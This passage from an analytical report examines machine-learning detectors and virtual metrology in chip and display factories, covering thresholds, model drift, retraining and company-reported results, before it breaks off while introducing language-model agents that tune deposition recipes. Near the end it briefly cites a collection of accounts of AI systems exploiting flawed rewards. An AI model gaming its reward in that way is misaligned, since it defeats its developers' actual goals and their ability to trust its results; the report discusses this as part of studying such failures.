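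Inspection engineers can fairly object that they do not choose detectors by accuracy alone. Baitieva and colleagues' 2% measure comes from industrial practice. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold for each application, because benchmark accuracy does not show that a detector suits a production process.

The right threshold also depends on whether a second inspection follows. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* contrasts a detector whose missed defects face a second inspection with one whose output leaves the factory directly. In the two-detector example, suppose a second inspection catches 90% of the bad dies that reach it and never rejects a good one. Detector A then costs 19,800 and detector B costs 20,980, a small difference. If the second inspection catches 95%, B is cheaper, at 10,980 against 14,800.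 A lenient detector early in the line may therefore be sensible.

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) uses a stricter and better test than accuracy on a public benchmark. The machine must do at least as well as human inspectors on the same set of pharmaceutical vials. It inspects each vial ten times and must classify it correctly at least seven times. This test is still lenient, because a defective vial that the machine passes three times out of ten counts as a success, even though it would escape 30% of the time on a line that inspected each vial once.

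The same study reports a true positive rate of 99.4% and a true negative rate of 95.8% for whole vials. If "positive" means a good vial, as the proportions of the two classes suggest, the machine rejected 0.6% of good vials and passed 4.2% of defective ones. Good vials would then make up about 80% of the test, so the overall accuracy of 98.7% would mostly reflect how well the machine classified them.

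Choosing a threshold by cost solves the problem with detector B if the engineer knows the escape rate. Measuring a low rate takes many defective items. MVTec AD has an average of 84 defective test images per category, so one escape is a rate of 1.2%. Even if a detector catches all 84, its true escape rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. The rate could be higher for new types of defect or for images that differ from those in the test.

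Engineers also learn about the two kinds of error at different times. People who recheck rejected dies find false rejects within hours or days, but an escape may not be found until final test, months later, or until it is in a customer's product. Unless the fab also audits dies that passed, an engineer who adjusts the threshold in response to visible mistakes will tend to make the detector more lenient. Reported yield will then rise, partly because the fab discards fewer good dies and partly because it ships more bad ones.

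## Production data: models that lose accuracy without an alarm

When a detector passes a bad die, a later test may still catch it. Wrong predictions from virtual metrology are harder to catch, because fabs use virtual metrology to avoid measuring every wafer. Several teams have tested virtual metrology models on real production records, which are stronger evidence than simulations. However, the records show only lost accuracy, and no team reports that a bad prediction ruined any product.

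### Why most errors go unseen

*Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012) uses six months of data from one chamber in a working fab. The chamber removes material from wafers with electrically charged gas. The fab had measured 793 of the 18,513 wafers with usable records, about one in 23, so nobody could check predictions for the rest.

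Each wafer took about five minutes to etch, and its measurement came back several hours later. Suppose the delay is four hours and the chamber's behaviour changes just after a sampled wafer. The chamber etches 23 more wafers up to the next sample and another 48 before that sample's result comes back, so engineers see the first sign of trouble after about 71 wafers. They may want a second abnormal reading before they act, which takes 23 more.

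Successful virtual metrology can make a model's loss of accuracy harder to detect. Xie and Stearrett (2021), in *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process*, expect their model for a deposition step at Samsung's Austin factory to reduce the number of physical measurements. That saves money but leaves fewer direct checks on the model.

Maintenance, tool wear and new suppliers can change the relationship a model has learned. Lynn, MacGearailt and Ringwood explain in *Real-time virtual metrology and control for plasma etch* (2012) that a replacement part may look identical to the old one, but microscopic differences in its electrical connections can change the plasma considerably.

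Some of these changes produce unfamiliar sensor readings that software can detect, but others do not. Suppose the same set of readings corresponds to an etch rate of 100 before maintenance and 97 afterwards. Every reading is in its usual range and the model still predicts 100, so only measuring a wafer can reveal the error.

Even a broken sensor may go unnoticed. About 500 of the 715 inputs in Xie and Stearrett's data had values for only around half the wafers. They got the best results by filling each gap with the last reading from the same tool and sensor. This is sensible for short gaps, but it would make a sensor that had stopped reporting look steady.

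### One chamber through 18 maintenance cycles

The chamber that Lynn and colleagues studied went through 18 maintenance cycles, averaging about 1,030 wafers and 44 measurements each. An earlier study of the same chamber, *Weighted windowed PLS models for virtual metrology* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt), trained one model on the first 270 measured wafers and left it unchanged. That model failed to follow a later shift in the etch rate. A second model started with the same wafers but was retrained after every new measurement, with more weight given to those made since the last maintenance. It explained 73% of the variation in the remaining 524 measurements.

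The later study did slightly better using less past data. Its best model used only the last 70 measured wafers, or roughly a cycle and a half, and had an average error of 1.15% on 493 measured wafers. More than 11,000 unmeasured wafers went through the chamber over the same period. Applying the 1.15% figure to them is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one if the fab chose which wafers to measure without regard to how the chamber was behaving.

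Lynn and colleagues also found that maintenance moved the chamber between four operating states. One state occurred in only a single cycle, and models specialised for the other states could not predict its etch rates accurately. They suggest measuring more wafers whenever a chamber enters an unfamiliar state. One of their methods helps identify such states, because it gives every prediction a margin of error that widens as the sensor readings move away from the training data. They acknowledge that this works only if the change appears in the readings.

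Testing a model on wafers from the same periods as its training wafers can hide its loss of accuracy over time. A neural network had an average error of 1.63% when the test wafers came after the training wafers, as they would in production, but 1.26% when the researchers interleaved the two groups. The error of a simpler linear method hardly changed (1.23% and 1.25%, respectively), so interleaving understates the error of some models more than others.

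### A supplier moves its factory

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses production records that show both gradual wear and sudden changes in materials. The researchers are mostly from Merck, which sells chemicals to chip factories. They had five years of data, about 1,200 batches, on one product that Merck typically makes three or four times a week. Their model, a random forest, averages many decision trees to predict one quality measure of the finished batch from raw-material tests and factory conditions.

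During the five years, a raw-material vendor moved production to another site, and about 30% of the batches reflect the change. When Gao and colleagues plotted the material data, the batches from before and after the move formed two groups that hardly overlapped. They also found a slower drift over more than 40 months, which they attribute to causes such as worn equipment, changing temperature and humidity, and ageing materials.

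They compared each error with the control range, the distance between the company's upper and lower limits for the product. They rated errors of up to a quarter of the range as good, errors between a quarter and a half as mediocre, and larger errors as poor. If the model predicts the exact middle of the range for a batch and the error is poor, the batch is outside the limits.

Without retraining, errors larger than the entire control range persisted under both sudden and gradual drift, and many were more than twice the range. Retraining every five batches roughly halved the number of mediocre predictions after sudden drift and cut poor ones by 25–30%. Under gradual drift, it cut mediocre predictions by up to about 20% and poor ones by 10–15%. Gao and colleagues also report that out-of-range predictions fell by about 80% in their plots of individual batches, but they do not explain why this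 drop is so much larger. The benchmark figures are safer to rely on because they come from a comparison of several retraining strategies.

Retraining every 100 batches helped much less, probably because 100 batches take more than six months to make. Under gradual drift, retraining at this interval on only the latest 100 batches made some types of error up to 40% more common than with no retraining.

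Merck's schedule would be hard to copy in a fab. Merck gets five measured results from five batches, which take about ten days. If a fab measures 4.3% of its wafers, an etch chamber has to process about 116 wafers to provide five measured results.

Gao and colleagues chose a fixed schedule partly because a system that waits for signs of drift reacts only after it has made bad predictions. This is a fair objection to systems that monitor prediction errors. But the vendor's move was clearly visible in the raw-material data, which the company had before it made the batches, so checking the inputs could have given an earlier warning.

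### How well the error margins warned of trouble

Gao and colleagues also gave each prediction an interval intended to contain the true value 90% of the time. They used conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the model's errors on data held out during training. The method's guarantee assumes that new batches resemble the old ones, but not that errors follow a normal distribution.

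The single-number predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When the researchers flagged every batch whose interval crossed a limit, they caught more than 80%.

However, the study gives no false-alarm rate, and the method may have flagged many good batches too. Wide intervals make it easy to catch bad batches, and with frequent retraining the intervals were about half as wide as the control range. An interval that wide, if centred on the prediction, crosses a limit whenever the prediction is in the top or bottom quarter of the range.

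With little or no retraining, drift also made the intervals contain the true value less often than intended. Their average coverage approached 90% only when the researchers retrained every five batches. Even then, coverage was above 90% for batches with results near the middle of the range and below 90% for those near the limits, especially the upper one. Gao and colleagues think this is most likely because extreme results have causes that nobody recorded.

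They argue that this matters less in practice, because the system recommends combinations of raw materials that it predicts will land mid-range, where the intervals are most reliable. But they sorted the batches by actual result, and the system can choose only by predicted result. If a model predicted mid-range for every batch, with a 90% interval around it, the interval would contain every batch that landed near the middle and miss those at the extremes. Coverage would be 100% for batches that landed in the middle, but the interval around a mid-range prediction would contain the actual result only 90% of the time. The published figures therefore don't establish the extra safety margin.

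### A good test followed by a bad year

A model can pass a realistic test and fail soon afterwards. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two sets of etching data. The team, from Samsung Electronics and two Korean universities, predicted the width of tiny features on 899 wafers in the first set and 5,798 in the second. They ordered the wafers by time, trained the models on the first 25%, tuned them on the next 5% and tested them on the next 10%. They then ran each model on the last 60%, which they had not used for any modelling decisions.

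Some of their models stayed fixed after training. Others, including the team's own system, GRAPE, adjusted after every wafer. GRAPE adds two corrections to a fixed linear model. The first changes the weight of sensor features that were associated with large errors in training. The second uses running averages of recent errors for the whole line, each tool and each chamber, and corrects faster for extreme shifts. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of five models.

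| Model | First set, test | First set, last 60% | Second set, test | Second set, last 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
| Transformer (a neural network), fixed | 0.182 | 1.302 | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Linear, adjusting | 0.165 | 0.988 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| AdaOTP, adjusting | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0.784 | 0.815 |
| GRAPE, adjusting | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |

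In the first set, the fixed linear model was only 4% worse than GRAPE in the test. Its error then grew to more than seven times its earlier value, because the feature width had jumped to a new level and the fixed models kept predicting values near the old one. An engineer who chose between these models by their test scores would have had almost no warning of this increase.

The adjusting linear model shows that adjusting after every wafer was not enough by itself. When Choi and colleagues removed GRAPE's running averages of recent errors, its error on the last 60% of the first set rose from 0.21 to 1.23. They also tested two versions with a different fixed model and one with a different rule for updating the feature weights. All three did about as well as GRAPE in the test but had errors of 0.73 to 0.77 later.

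The results were less dramatic in the second set, where the fixed linear model was already poor in the test, so its weakness was visible. GRAPE had the lowest error but explained only 21% of the variation in the last 60% of the data.

R², the share of variation that a model explains, can rise while the model's errors grow. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. On the first set, GRAPE's R² rose from 0.19 in the test to 0.96 afterwards, although its typical error grew by 27%. Because of the jump, the measured widths varied more than five times as much in the later period, so even the larger error was a much smaller share of the variation. A fab that monitored only R² would have concluded that the model had improved.

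These results are also close to a best case, because each wafer's true value became available as soon as the model predicted it. Suppose a correction halves the remaining error with every measured wafer, so that about 6% is left after four measurements. That takes four wafers if the fab measures each one immediately, but 92 if it measures one in 23, plus those the tool processes while waiting for results.

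### A display line that tests 0.3% of its panels

Display factories can have even fewer measurements. Li, Ba and colleagues report in *TEG Electrical Virtual Measurement and Monitoring Based on Interpretable Machine Learning Method* that electrical testing covers about 0.3% of production at TCL China Star, a maker of display panels. Their system uses sensor data from six process steps to predict the threshold voltage, at which the transistors controlling the pixels switch on, and the current they then carry. It predicts these values at 16 points on every glass sheet, usually more than two days before a test could provide them.

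The team reports an accuracy above 95%, but an R² of only 0.6 for the threshold voltage and 0.5 for the current. Both can be true because a voltage prediction counts as accurate if it is within 0.6 volts of the measurement, a tolerance the team chose in light of what the model could achieve. If the errors are normally distributed, these figures imply that a model that always predicted the average voltage would be about 80% accurate.

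In operation, the system predicted values for ten thousand sheets, and the team reports six abnormal samples. At a testing rate of 0.3%, the factory would have measured about 30 of those sheets, far too few to show how many abnormal sheets the predictions missed.

The system retrains its model when accuracy on the tested sheets stays below a threshold for a period. It installs the new model only if that model is more accurate than the old one. This protects the factory from a bad update, but the old model has to perform poorly for a while before retraining starts.

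### Models that advise and models that control

TCL's system warns people about suspect glass. If its predictions drift, staff may overlook a bad sheet or waste time on a good one, but the predictions do not change how the factory makes the glass. A controller that uses such predictions passes their errors on to the product, as in the earlier case of a faulty gauge.

Lynn and colleagues saw something close to this in a real chamber. Their model estimated the etch rate ten times a second from electrical readings, and a controller adjusted the power to keep the estimate on target. They imitated some effects of maintenance by changing the electrical path from the chamber to ground. With a target of 4,500 ångströms (450 nanometres) a minute, the measured rates stayed within 0.3% of the target. At 5,500, the error reached 2.5% under the most extreme setting, where the plasma begins to behave differently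 and the model is less accurate.

The controller also raised the power at the start of each run in response to misleading estimates, which resulted from a rise in chamber pressure lasting about three seconds after the plasma ignites. The researchers had to switch the controller off for the first 2.5 seconds. Even so, errors of up to 2.5% compare well with the variation of up to 5% that they say can occur in production without such control. Feeding predictions to a controller can be worthwhile, but they warn that long-term drift may make the model invalid.

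Xie and Stearrett are more optimistic. Their best models had an R² of nearly 0.7 on test data, and they expect that a controller using the predictions would reduce process variation by 70%. At best, this would be a 70% cut in the variance, which reduces the typical deviation by about 45%. The estimate also assumes that the relation the models learned stays the same once the controller starts to act on it.

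Their R² is also weak for this purpose because it describes how well a straight line fits the plot of predicted against measured values. A model that predicted exactly 3 nanometres too high on every wafer would have an R² of 1, but a controller using it would miss its target every time.

One response is to keep several models and switch between them. *Advanced Process Control Using Virtual Metrology to Cope With Etcher Condition Change* proposes this for etching, where the relation between equipment data and feature width changes with the tool's condition. Switching helps when the tool returns to a familiar condition, but Lynn and colleagues' rare fourth state shows that the tool may enter an unfamiliar one.

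### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Once people or controllers act on predictions, the factory's records no longer show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a deposition tool adds 2 nanometres a second, so it needs 50 seconds to make a 100-nanometre film. As the deposition rate slowly falls, the controller lengthens the process to 52 seconds and then 54 to keep the film at 100 nanometres. The records now contain three times and a single thickness. If no sensor shows the falling rate, a model retrained on these records will learn that time has no effect on thickness. Its accuracy score will be excellent for as long as the controller works, because predicting 100 is always right. The mistake would matter when an engineer used the model to choose the time for a thicker film.

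Successful warnings can have a similar effect. *Application of PI-VM for management of the metal target plasma etching processes* describes a model for OLED display production that could warn of defects two to three hours earlier. If engineers prevent the defects by cleaning the chamber at each alarm, the records will show the sensor readings that triggered the alarm, followed by good panels. If the records don't mention the cleaning, a model retrained on them could learn that those readings are harmless and stop giving the alarm.

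A recommendation system also changes which cases it can learn from. Merck's system is designed to choose raw materials that should put the product mid-range. If it works, fewer batches will land near the control limits, where the model is already weakest and more examples would help most. But each recommended batch also tests the prediction that led to it, so retraining can correct the errors that affect the system's choices.

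The size of these effects in practice is unclear. Gao et al. and Choi et al. tested predictions by replaying old records, so the predictions could not affect what the factory did next. Their retraining results may therefore be too optimistic for a system that controls the process it predicts.

### Is drift a wrong objective?

When a model that only advises drifts, the problem is fairly clearly not objective misspecification. The model's objective is to predict the true thickness, and its owners would be happy if it did so perfectly. Drift makes the predictions less accurate, but the objective is still the right one.

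There is a stronger case for calling drift a form of misspecification when a controller acts on the predictions, because the controller optimises the predicted thickness while its owners care about the real one. This makes no practical difference while the two agree. After drift, improving the controller would only make it hold the wrong thickness more precisely.

Many engineers would call this ordinary model maintenance, and they have dealt with it for a long time. In 2012, Wu, Cheng and Kong, in *Dynamic-Moving-Window Scheme for Virtual-Metrology Model Refreshing*, were already refining how a display-line model replaces old training data. Simple schemes discard the oldest sample. To keep examples of rare conditions longer, Wu, Cheng and Kong group similar samples and discard the oldest member of the largest group once that group exceeds a set size. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023),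 in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, list failure to retrain among risky practices in using AI.

The maintenance view fits most of the published evidence better. Retraining or a running correction reduced the errors without anyone having to reconsider the factory's goals. No optimiser exploited the errors in these tests. The models became inaccurate because the process changed, and they would have done so even if nobody had acted on their predictions.

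Maintenance also has objectives, though, and those can be wrong in the strict sense. TCL's system retrains when too few predictions fall within the tolerance. If its voltage predictions all became 0.1 volts too high, accuracy would fall only from 95.8% to about 94.6%, assuming normally distributed errors. Over 30 tested sheets with 16 points each, this would add about six misses in 480 readings, which could easily happen by chance. The average error would show the shift more clearly, but it would help only if the system used it to decide when to retrain.

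## Reports from operating factories

Most evidence about what happens when a factory acts on a model's output every day comes from company announcements, annual reports and conference papers by fab engineers. Tests on stored records cannot show this. TSMC, SK hynix, LG Display, Samsung Display and BOE have all published accounts of learning systems in their plants, and nearly all the gains they describe are figures from the company or its supplier. None of these accounts describes a system that gamed its objective or made errors that nobody noticed. The closest case is a defect classifier at Samsung Display that missed most defects of one kind, but its engineers knew about the problem.

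### Predictions that steer the process

SK hynix, which makes memory chips, is the clearest public case of a fab that controls its process with predicted measurements. In December 2022 it began using the virtual metrology software Panoptes VM in mass production, at the step that deposits thin films. The software comes from Gauss Labs, which SK hynix funds, and predicts each film's thickness and refractive index (how strongly it bends light) from readings such as pressure, temperature and gas flow. As Moon reported in *SK Starts Wafer Process AI 'PanoptesVM' Operation* (2023), SK hynix said in January 2023 that process variation had fallen by 21.5% and that yield had improved, though it didn't say by how much.

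Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* gives a later figure of about 29%, which SK hynix reached by feeding the predictions to its process controllers. The software had made predictions for more than 50 million wafers by early 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* (2024). That total must count many wafers several times, probably once for each deposition step. For comparison, TSMC puts the combined capacity of its four main 300 mm sites at just over 13 million wafers.

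None of these accounts explains how SK hynix calculated the 29%. If the standard deviation fell by 29%, the variance halved, but if the variance fell by 29%, the standard deviation fell by only 16%. The figure's meaning also depends on whether engineers used measured or predicted film values. The controller holds the predictions near the target, as it would the readings of a faulty gauge, so their variation will fall even if the real films improve less. Comparing physically measured wafers from before and after the change would show how much the films improved, and SK hynix presumably has the data.

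In The Asia Business Daily's *AI Transformed Yields... The Future of Manufacturing Shown by Hynix* (2025), the chief executive of Gauss Labs describes tens of thousands of models running at once, one for each set of process conditions, with automatic relearning. So many models are hard to supervise. If software checked the errors of 20,000 healthy models once a day against limits of three standard deviations, chance alone would set off about 54 alarms a day. Engineers would have to widen the limits or ignore many of the alarms, and either would make a slow drift in one model easier to miss. The interview doesn't mention this problem, but it does mention that the software detected temperature changes of 0.3 degrees and anomalies that recurred just after operators changed shifts, which people might well have overlooked.

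SK hynix (2026) describes later using the predictions to find differences between tools that were hard to analyse before because the fab measured so few wafers from each. This is a good use of virtual metrology, but the scarcity of measurements also makes the result harder to check. If the model predicts that one tool's films are 1 nanometre thicker than another's, the tools may differ or the model may be wrong. A second project helps by calculating how much each input influences a prediction of overlay, the alignment between one patterned layer and the next. SK hynix has used this calculation in production since 2025 to trace abnormalities to their causes. Engineers can also use it to notice when a prediction depends on an input that has no plausible physical connection to overlay.

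Samsung Display has used virtual metrology for plasma etching in the mass production of OLED screens. In *Data-driven plasma science-based plasma etching process design*, Park, Seong and colleagues (2024) report that it recovered about 25% of the yield loss over eight years. They do not give the starting yield, so the size of the gain is unclear. A plant with an 80% yield would gain 5 percentage points, and one with a 95% yield would gain 1.25. A plant also changes its tools, products and staff over eight years, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the predictions.

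### A forecast that became a result

LG Display makes OLED panels in more than 140 steps over more than a month. In December 2024 it announced an "AI production system" that checks the whole process for abnormal readings and links them to possible causes. *LGD Introduces AI in OLED Manufacturing Process* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024) reported that the company expected to save more than 200 billion won a year. Eight months later, the company said the system had improved profitability by more than 200 billion won (about US$144 million), according to *LG Display eyes 30% improvement in productivity through AI* (The Korea Times, 2025).

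Neither article explains how LG Display calculated its figure, and a cost saving is a different quantity from an improvement in profitability. The company may have met its forecast, but the second number could also be the first one restated.

LG Display's other main claim, in *Revolutionizing OLED Manufacturing Processes with an 'AI Production System'!*, is that the average time to find the cause of a quality problem and fix it fell from three weeks to two days. Faster fixes mean the line makes fewer bad panels in the meantime, but time to a fix is an incomplete objective because it leaves out whether problems come back. Suppose engineers used to close ten problems in three weeks each and none came back, and now close ten in two days each but four come back a month later because the software pointed to the wrong cause. The average time would still have fallen by about 90%. A count of recurring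 problems would reveal this, but LG Display has not published one.

The system can also stop equipment it judges faulty. Staff will notice a needless stop at once but may not learn of a missed fault until a later test. The same imbalance tends to make inspection engineers too lenient.

LG Innotek, which makes camera modules in a neighbouring industry, offers a rare public example of software that sets recipes. LG Innotek (2024) reports that its "AI process recipe" cut defects on key inspection items by up to 90%, which is the best result rather than the typical one. The figure covers only those items, so it doesn't show what happened to other properties, which are the most at risk when an optimiser works from an incomplete objective. The reduction may still be real and valuable, and the company reports no side effects.

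LG Display and SK hynix both want more autonomous systems, though these are only ambitions so far. The Asia Business Daily reports that LG Display's chief executive called in January 2026 for an AI system that "sets and executes its own goals", as part of a plan that includes production and quality. SK hynix intends to use detailed computer models of its factories to work towards "fully autonomous fab operations", according to NVIDIA (2026). If a system did set its own goals, engineers could no longer check its objective by reading a formula.

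### Detectors on display lines

Display engineers publish more detail about inspection than about process control. BOE, a Chinese panel maker, has installed defect detectors in its liquid-crystal display plants. *Deep Learning Enables Intelligent Defect Detection and Interception in LCD Manufacturing* (Xiao, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives some results.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defects intercepted at the edge of the panel | 10% | 75% |
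| Good items wrongly flagged | 3% | 1.4% |
| Panels with suspected defects that BOE scrapped | 40–100% | 20–60% |
| Average repair time | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |

Defects also fell further down the line, which suggests that the scrap rate did not drop because the plant let more defects through. Bright spots in finished television modules fell by 40% and line defects in laptop modules fell by 55%. A more lenient detector upstream would have increased both kinds of defect.

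The system combines reports from several inspection stations and sends a spot for repair if the stations' combined weight at that spot is high enough. Each station's weight is

w = α × R + β × E

where R is the share of its reported spots that match known defects, E is the share of its reports that prove valid, and α and β are constants that engineers choose. This is a reasonable way to ignore an unreliable station. It could also silence a station that sees something new. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. Station A has R = 0.6 and E = 0.7, so its weight is 0.65 and it can trigger a repair alone. Station B detects a faint defect that no other test finds. Few of its spots match known defects, so it has R = 0.1 and E = 0.3, and its weight is 0.2. A spot that only B reports never goes for repair, and if nobody looks at it, it never becomes a known defect that would raise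 B's weight.

BOE has some protection against this because people review some of the images and engineers refine the weights by defect type and severity. Xiao and colleagues do not report that the problem occurred, but if it did, the plant's own figures would look normal because they depend on the list of known defects.

The same system adjusts its threshold to production demand. When the plant is busy, it flags only the most likely defects, and when demand is lower, it sends more spots for checking. Managers may be right to make this trade-off, and it is not a misspecified objective because they chose it openly, but it makes the defect count depend on demand. Suppose panels have 100 real defects a day, of which the plant finds 90 in quiet months and 70 in busy ones. In busy months, recorded defects fall by 22% while missed defects rise from 10 to 30 a day. Anyone who used the recorded number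 to judge the production line or train another model would wrongly conclude that the process runs better when the plant is busy.

The best outcome measure in any of these accounts is the number of panels that were dead when they reached the customer, reported for another BOE plant, in Fuzhou. A detector can improve the factory's own figures by passing more panels, but doing so would not reduce this number. Liu, Yin and colleagues, in *AI-Empowered Display Industry* (2025), report that a plant-wide inspection system cut missed detections in the first stage of production by 0.27 percentage points, or 38%, which implies a fall from about 0.71% to 0.44%. They also report that at least 30% fewer dead panels reached customers.

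The Fuzhou engineers do not give the number of dead panels behind this figure or the period they compared. A fall from ten to seven, for example, could easily be chance. BOE also changed how it repaired panels when it introduced the system in that stage in June 2024, so better repairs probably explain part of the improvement. Wider coverage is another likely cause, since the share of colour images inspected rose from 31% to 100%.

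The Fuzhou paper reports a 63% fall in quality incidents, which means more than a third still happen. The engineers describe none of these, so nobody outside BOE can tell whether the software missed them, caused them or had nothing to do with them.

### The nearest thing to a published failure

On its repair lines, Samsung Display has to tell apart two kinds of particle that look alike in photographs. A particle on top of the panel is harmless, but one trapped between its layers means the panel is defective. The company trained a classifier to do this, and it worked on established products. But new products have different circuit patterns, and the company has hardly any pictures of their defects when production starts. Lim, Kim and Shin report in *Diffusion-Based AI Solutions for Stabilizing Automated OLED Cell Repair Processes* (2025) that a classifier given one example of a trapped particle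 on a new product recognised only 26.4% of such defects.

They solved the problem by making artificial examples. They trained an image generator on 497 defect images from older products, the one new defect, and 15 images of the new product without defects. The generator produced 60,000 pictures, software narrowed these down to 1,107, and engineers chose the best 61. With those in the training set, the classifier recognised 86.8% of the defects.

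Lim and colleagues do not say how many defects they tested the classifiers on, but their figures fit a test with 53. If the first classifier found 14 of them with no false alarms and the second found 46 with one false alarm, the detection rates and F1 scores would exactly match the published ones. With a sample of that size, the improved classifier's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 93%.

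Before the improvement, the classifier failed seriously in a real production setting, but the engineers caught the problem when they tested it. They considered it unusable and had people inspect the panels. The cause was a shortage of training data rather than gaming. Samsung Display says that since the improvement it no longer needs the many inspectors who used to make up for the classifier's poor accuracy on new products. With fewer people looking, a fall in accuracy could take longer to notice, and the improved classifier still missed about 13% of trapped particles in the test.

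In a related project, Kim, Ko and colleagues used artificial images to train a detector for dark spots on Samsung Display's OLED panels (*Improving Automated Inspection and Repair Performance in Display Manufacturing*, 2025). They say that such defects must not reach customers and that an F1 score below 95% is inadequate. An older rule-based method scored 93.0%. The new detector scored 96.2%, which they consider good enough to replace human operators.

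As in the earlier comparison of two detectors, a higher F1 score does not guarantee fewer escapes. The new detector may well miss fewer dark spots, but Kim and colleagues would have to publish its miss rate to show this. If a plant cared about escapes but chose its detector by F1 score, that would be a mild case of objective misspecification in the choice of system, regardless of what the detector learned.

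### A comparison without machine learning: the 2019 photoresist contamination

Chip factories sometimes discover expensive faults late even when no learning system is involved. The best-documented recent example, from TSMC's Fab 14B in Taiwan, is a useful comparison but not evidence about machine learning.

Photoresist is the light-sensitive liquid that chip factories spread on a wafer before printing a pattern. One batch from a supplier contained a wrongly treated component, which created a foreign polymer. TSMC (2019) says that it detected the effect "later on when the wafers deviated from normal yield", so neither the checks on incoming chemicals nor the inspections along the line caught it first. In its accounts for the year, TSMC dates the discovery to 19 January 2019. Four weeks later the company announced that it would scrap more wafers than it had first estimated.

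TSMC expected the incident to reduce its revenue for the quarter by about US$550 million. It also expected to recover the same amount in the next quarter by making replacement wafers, so most of that revenue was only delayed. It recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly US$110 million at the time. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites media reports of between 10,000 and 30,000 ruined wafers, but TSMC has confirmed neither number.

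TSMC also has not said when it first used the bad batch, so the time to detection is unknown and hard to estimate from the number of wafers. One of TSMC's four main sites now makes about 9,000 wafers a day on average, so 30,000 wafers could be a few days of a whole site's production or several weeks of production on a few lines.

A virtual metrology model might have done no better than the ordinary checks. If the tools applied and exposed the contaminated resist at the usual speeds, temperatures and doses, their sensor readings would have looked normal, and a model that relied on those readings would have predicted normal wafers. TSMC responded by strengthening inspection along the line and tightening its control of incoming materials, and later reported that it had added material checks at critical points in production.

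The same 2019 report says that TSMC was already using deep learning to classify wafer defects. Nothing public suggests that this software played any part in the incident. But if it had labelled early signs of the polymer as a harmless blemish, the press release could have been identical, because the resist would still have caused the damage and the yield would still have revealed it. The record of an ordinary process fault can therefore omit a learning system's mistake without anyone trying to hide it.

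### Why a failure might never become public

The photoresist incident, worth nearly 8% of the quarter's revenue, became public because it changed a listed company's financial guidance. A faulty model would usually cost far less. If a drifting model lowered yield by 0.3 percentage points in a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month, the loss would be equivalent to about 300 wafers a month. That is a lot of money to a process engineer but far too little to warrant a statement to investors. If yield normally varies by a percentage point from month to month, the fab itself may not notice the loss. No general rule requires a chipmaker to report a bad prediction that harmed only its own output.

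Companies also keep the relevant data secret. SK hynix says its yield improved but not by how much. Kim and colleagues could not publish real pictures of the panels they inspected, because Samsung Display treats the circuit patterns as trade secrets, so they illustrated their method with simplified artificial images. An honest account of a failure would have to reveal much more, including how many products were bad and how long the fab took to find out.

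Recall figures do not fill the gap. TSMC reported no major product recalls in 2019, although it scrapped the contaminated wafers that year to keep them from customers. For 2025, it reports no recalls that customers initiated over safety concerns. That is reassuring about dangerous chips, but it has little to do with faults that the factory caught itself or with a small rise in the share of chips that fail early.

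People in the industry describe difficulties in general terms. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on machine learning in fabs, Jeff David of PDF Solutions says that the data a model needs are missing when it has to make a prediction "more often than we'd like". Meghali Chopra, chief executive of the software company Sandbox Semiconductor, describes the fear that a model will link a process's performance to the day of the week. Neither names a fab or an incident. Both sell software that addresses these problems, so they have reason to mention them and to avoid embarrassing customers.

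Odd behaviour also goes unrecorded in academic research, where secrecy is a weaker explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including several that exploited a flawed reward. Sixteen were newly documented. Researchers had mostly told these accounts as anecdotes, and getting them written down took a deliberate effort. The examples in the collection's abstract come from physics experiments, manipulation of physical objects and video games, and its accounts of superhuman play all concern games. The introduction to those accounts cites industrial uses of reinforcement learning, such as running data centres, as successes.

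The lack of reported failures makes it unlikely that large ones are common. If a learning system had repeatedly ruined wafers on the scale of the photoresist contamination, the losses would have affected the company's results, and investors would have heard about them even if they never heard the cause. Small, lasting losses could still be common, because they would not appear in the public record.

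## Language-model agents that write process recipes

A large language model is a program trained on a huge collection of examples to produce text. An agent built on one can also run software, read the results and choose what to try next. In 2026, three research teams published studies in which such agents wrote or tuned process recipes. One team used a simulated deposition tool, another used commercial software that simulates how chip patterns print, and the third used a real deposition tool in a university laboratory. None of this work took place in a chip or display factory, but the researchers describe their instructions to the agents, what the agents did and what went wrong. Companies rarely describe their own plants in this detail.

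### Tuning a simulated deposition tool

Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The agents had to tune atomic layer deposition, which builds a film roughly a tenth of a nanometre at a time. In each cycle, the tool lets one gas into the chamber, clears out what remains, and then does the same with a second gas. Each gas reacts with a limited number of sites on the surface and stops when those are used up, so growth per cycle rises with dose length and then levels off, or saturates. Beyond that point, longer doses only waste gas and time.

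The agent had to find doses long enough for growth to saturate but not wastefully long. In each round it received the results so far and either asked for more experiments or set a flag declaring the process optimised, which ended the run without any outside check. Yanguas-Gil could compare the agent's result with the correct one afterwards, because the simulator's formula gives the exact saturated growth.

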